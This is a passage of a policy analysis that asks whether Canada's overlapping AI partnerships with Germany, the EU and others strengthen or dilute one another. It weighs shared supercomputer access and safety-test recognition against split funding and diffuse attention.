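### Do the agreements strengthen or dilute each other?

Carney wants many overlapping partnerships. Ottawa expects the Alliance for the Future to work with a "variable geometry of like-minded nations", meaning that different groups of countries will handle different problems. There is a good case for this, because the EU can open its market and supercomputers to Canada, which Germany cannot do alone, while Germany can buy a stake in Cohere or help pay for a laboratory without waiting for 26 other governments. Having several partners also fits the goal of sovereignty.

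Work under one agreement can also support work under another. LawZero could apply for time on European supercomputers to test its guardrail, although neither it nor the governments have announced such a plan. If Canada and Germany developed a good safety test, the EU–Canada work on recognising assessments might spread it to the rest of Europe. The broader strategic partnership that Carney and Merz are negotiating could bring the AI work regular attention from both leaders.

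The case against having so many agreements on the same subjects is mostly that they take attention and money. Officials have to prepare meetings, write statements and follow up for each one, and Solomon has no department of his own. Ministers may also find it easier to announce a new partnership than to finish an old one. The overlap makes failure harder to see, because a government can present one result as a success for several agreements. For instance, Ottawa could describe Canada's access to JUPITER as progress on the declaration's promise of computing capacity, even though that access came through EuroHPC.

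Scott thinks the countries involved will have to invest perhaps tens of billions of dollars and accept shared rules that may be hard to put into national law. Signing more agreements does not raise more money, so if Canada, Germany, Britain and the EU each set aside a little for every partnership, they could end up with many small programmes and none large enough to replace an American service.

So far, the overlap doesn't seem to have hurt bilateral cooperation between Canada and Germany. The LawZero offer and the German stake in Cohere both came while Berlin was also working with other partners. The overlap is a greater risk to the Sovereign Technology Alliance. Norway and Finland already take part in EuroHPC, and Finland hosts one of its largest supercomputers, so both can now share computing with Canada and Germany without joining the alliance. To attract them, the alliance would have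 to offer something that EuroHPC and the EU–Canada agreements do not, such as a jointly funded open model or real access to one another's government contracts. Ottawa suggested both in its June strategy, but neither government has yet made an offer that another country could accept.
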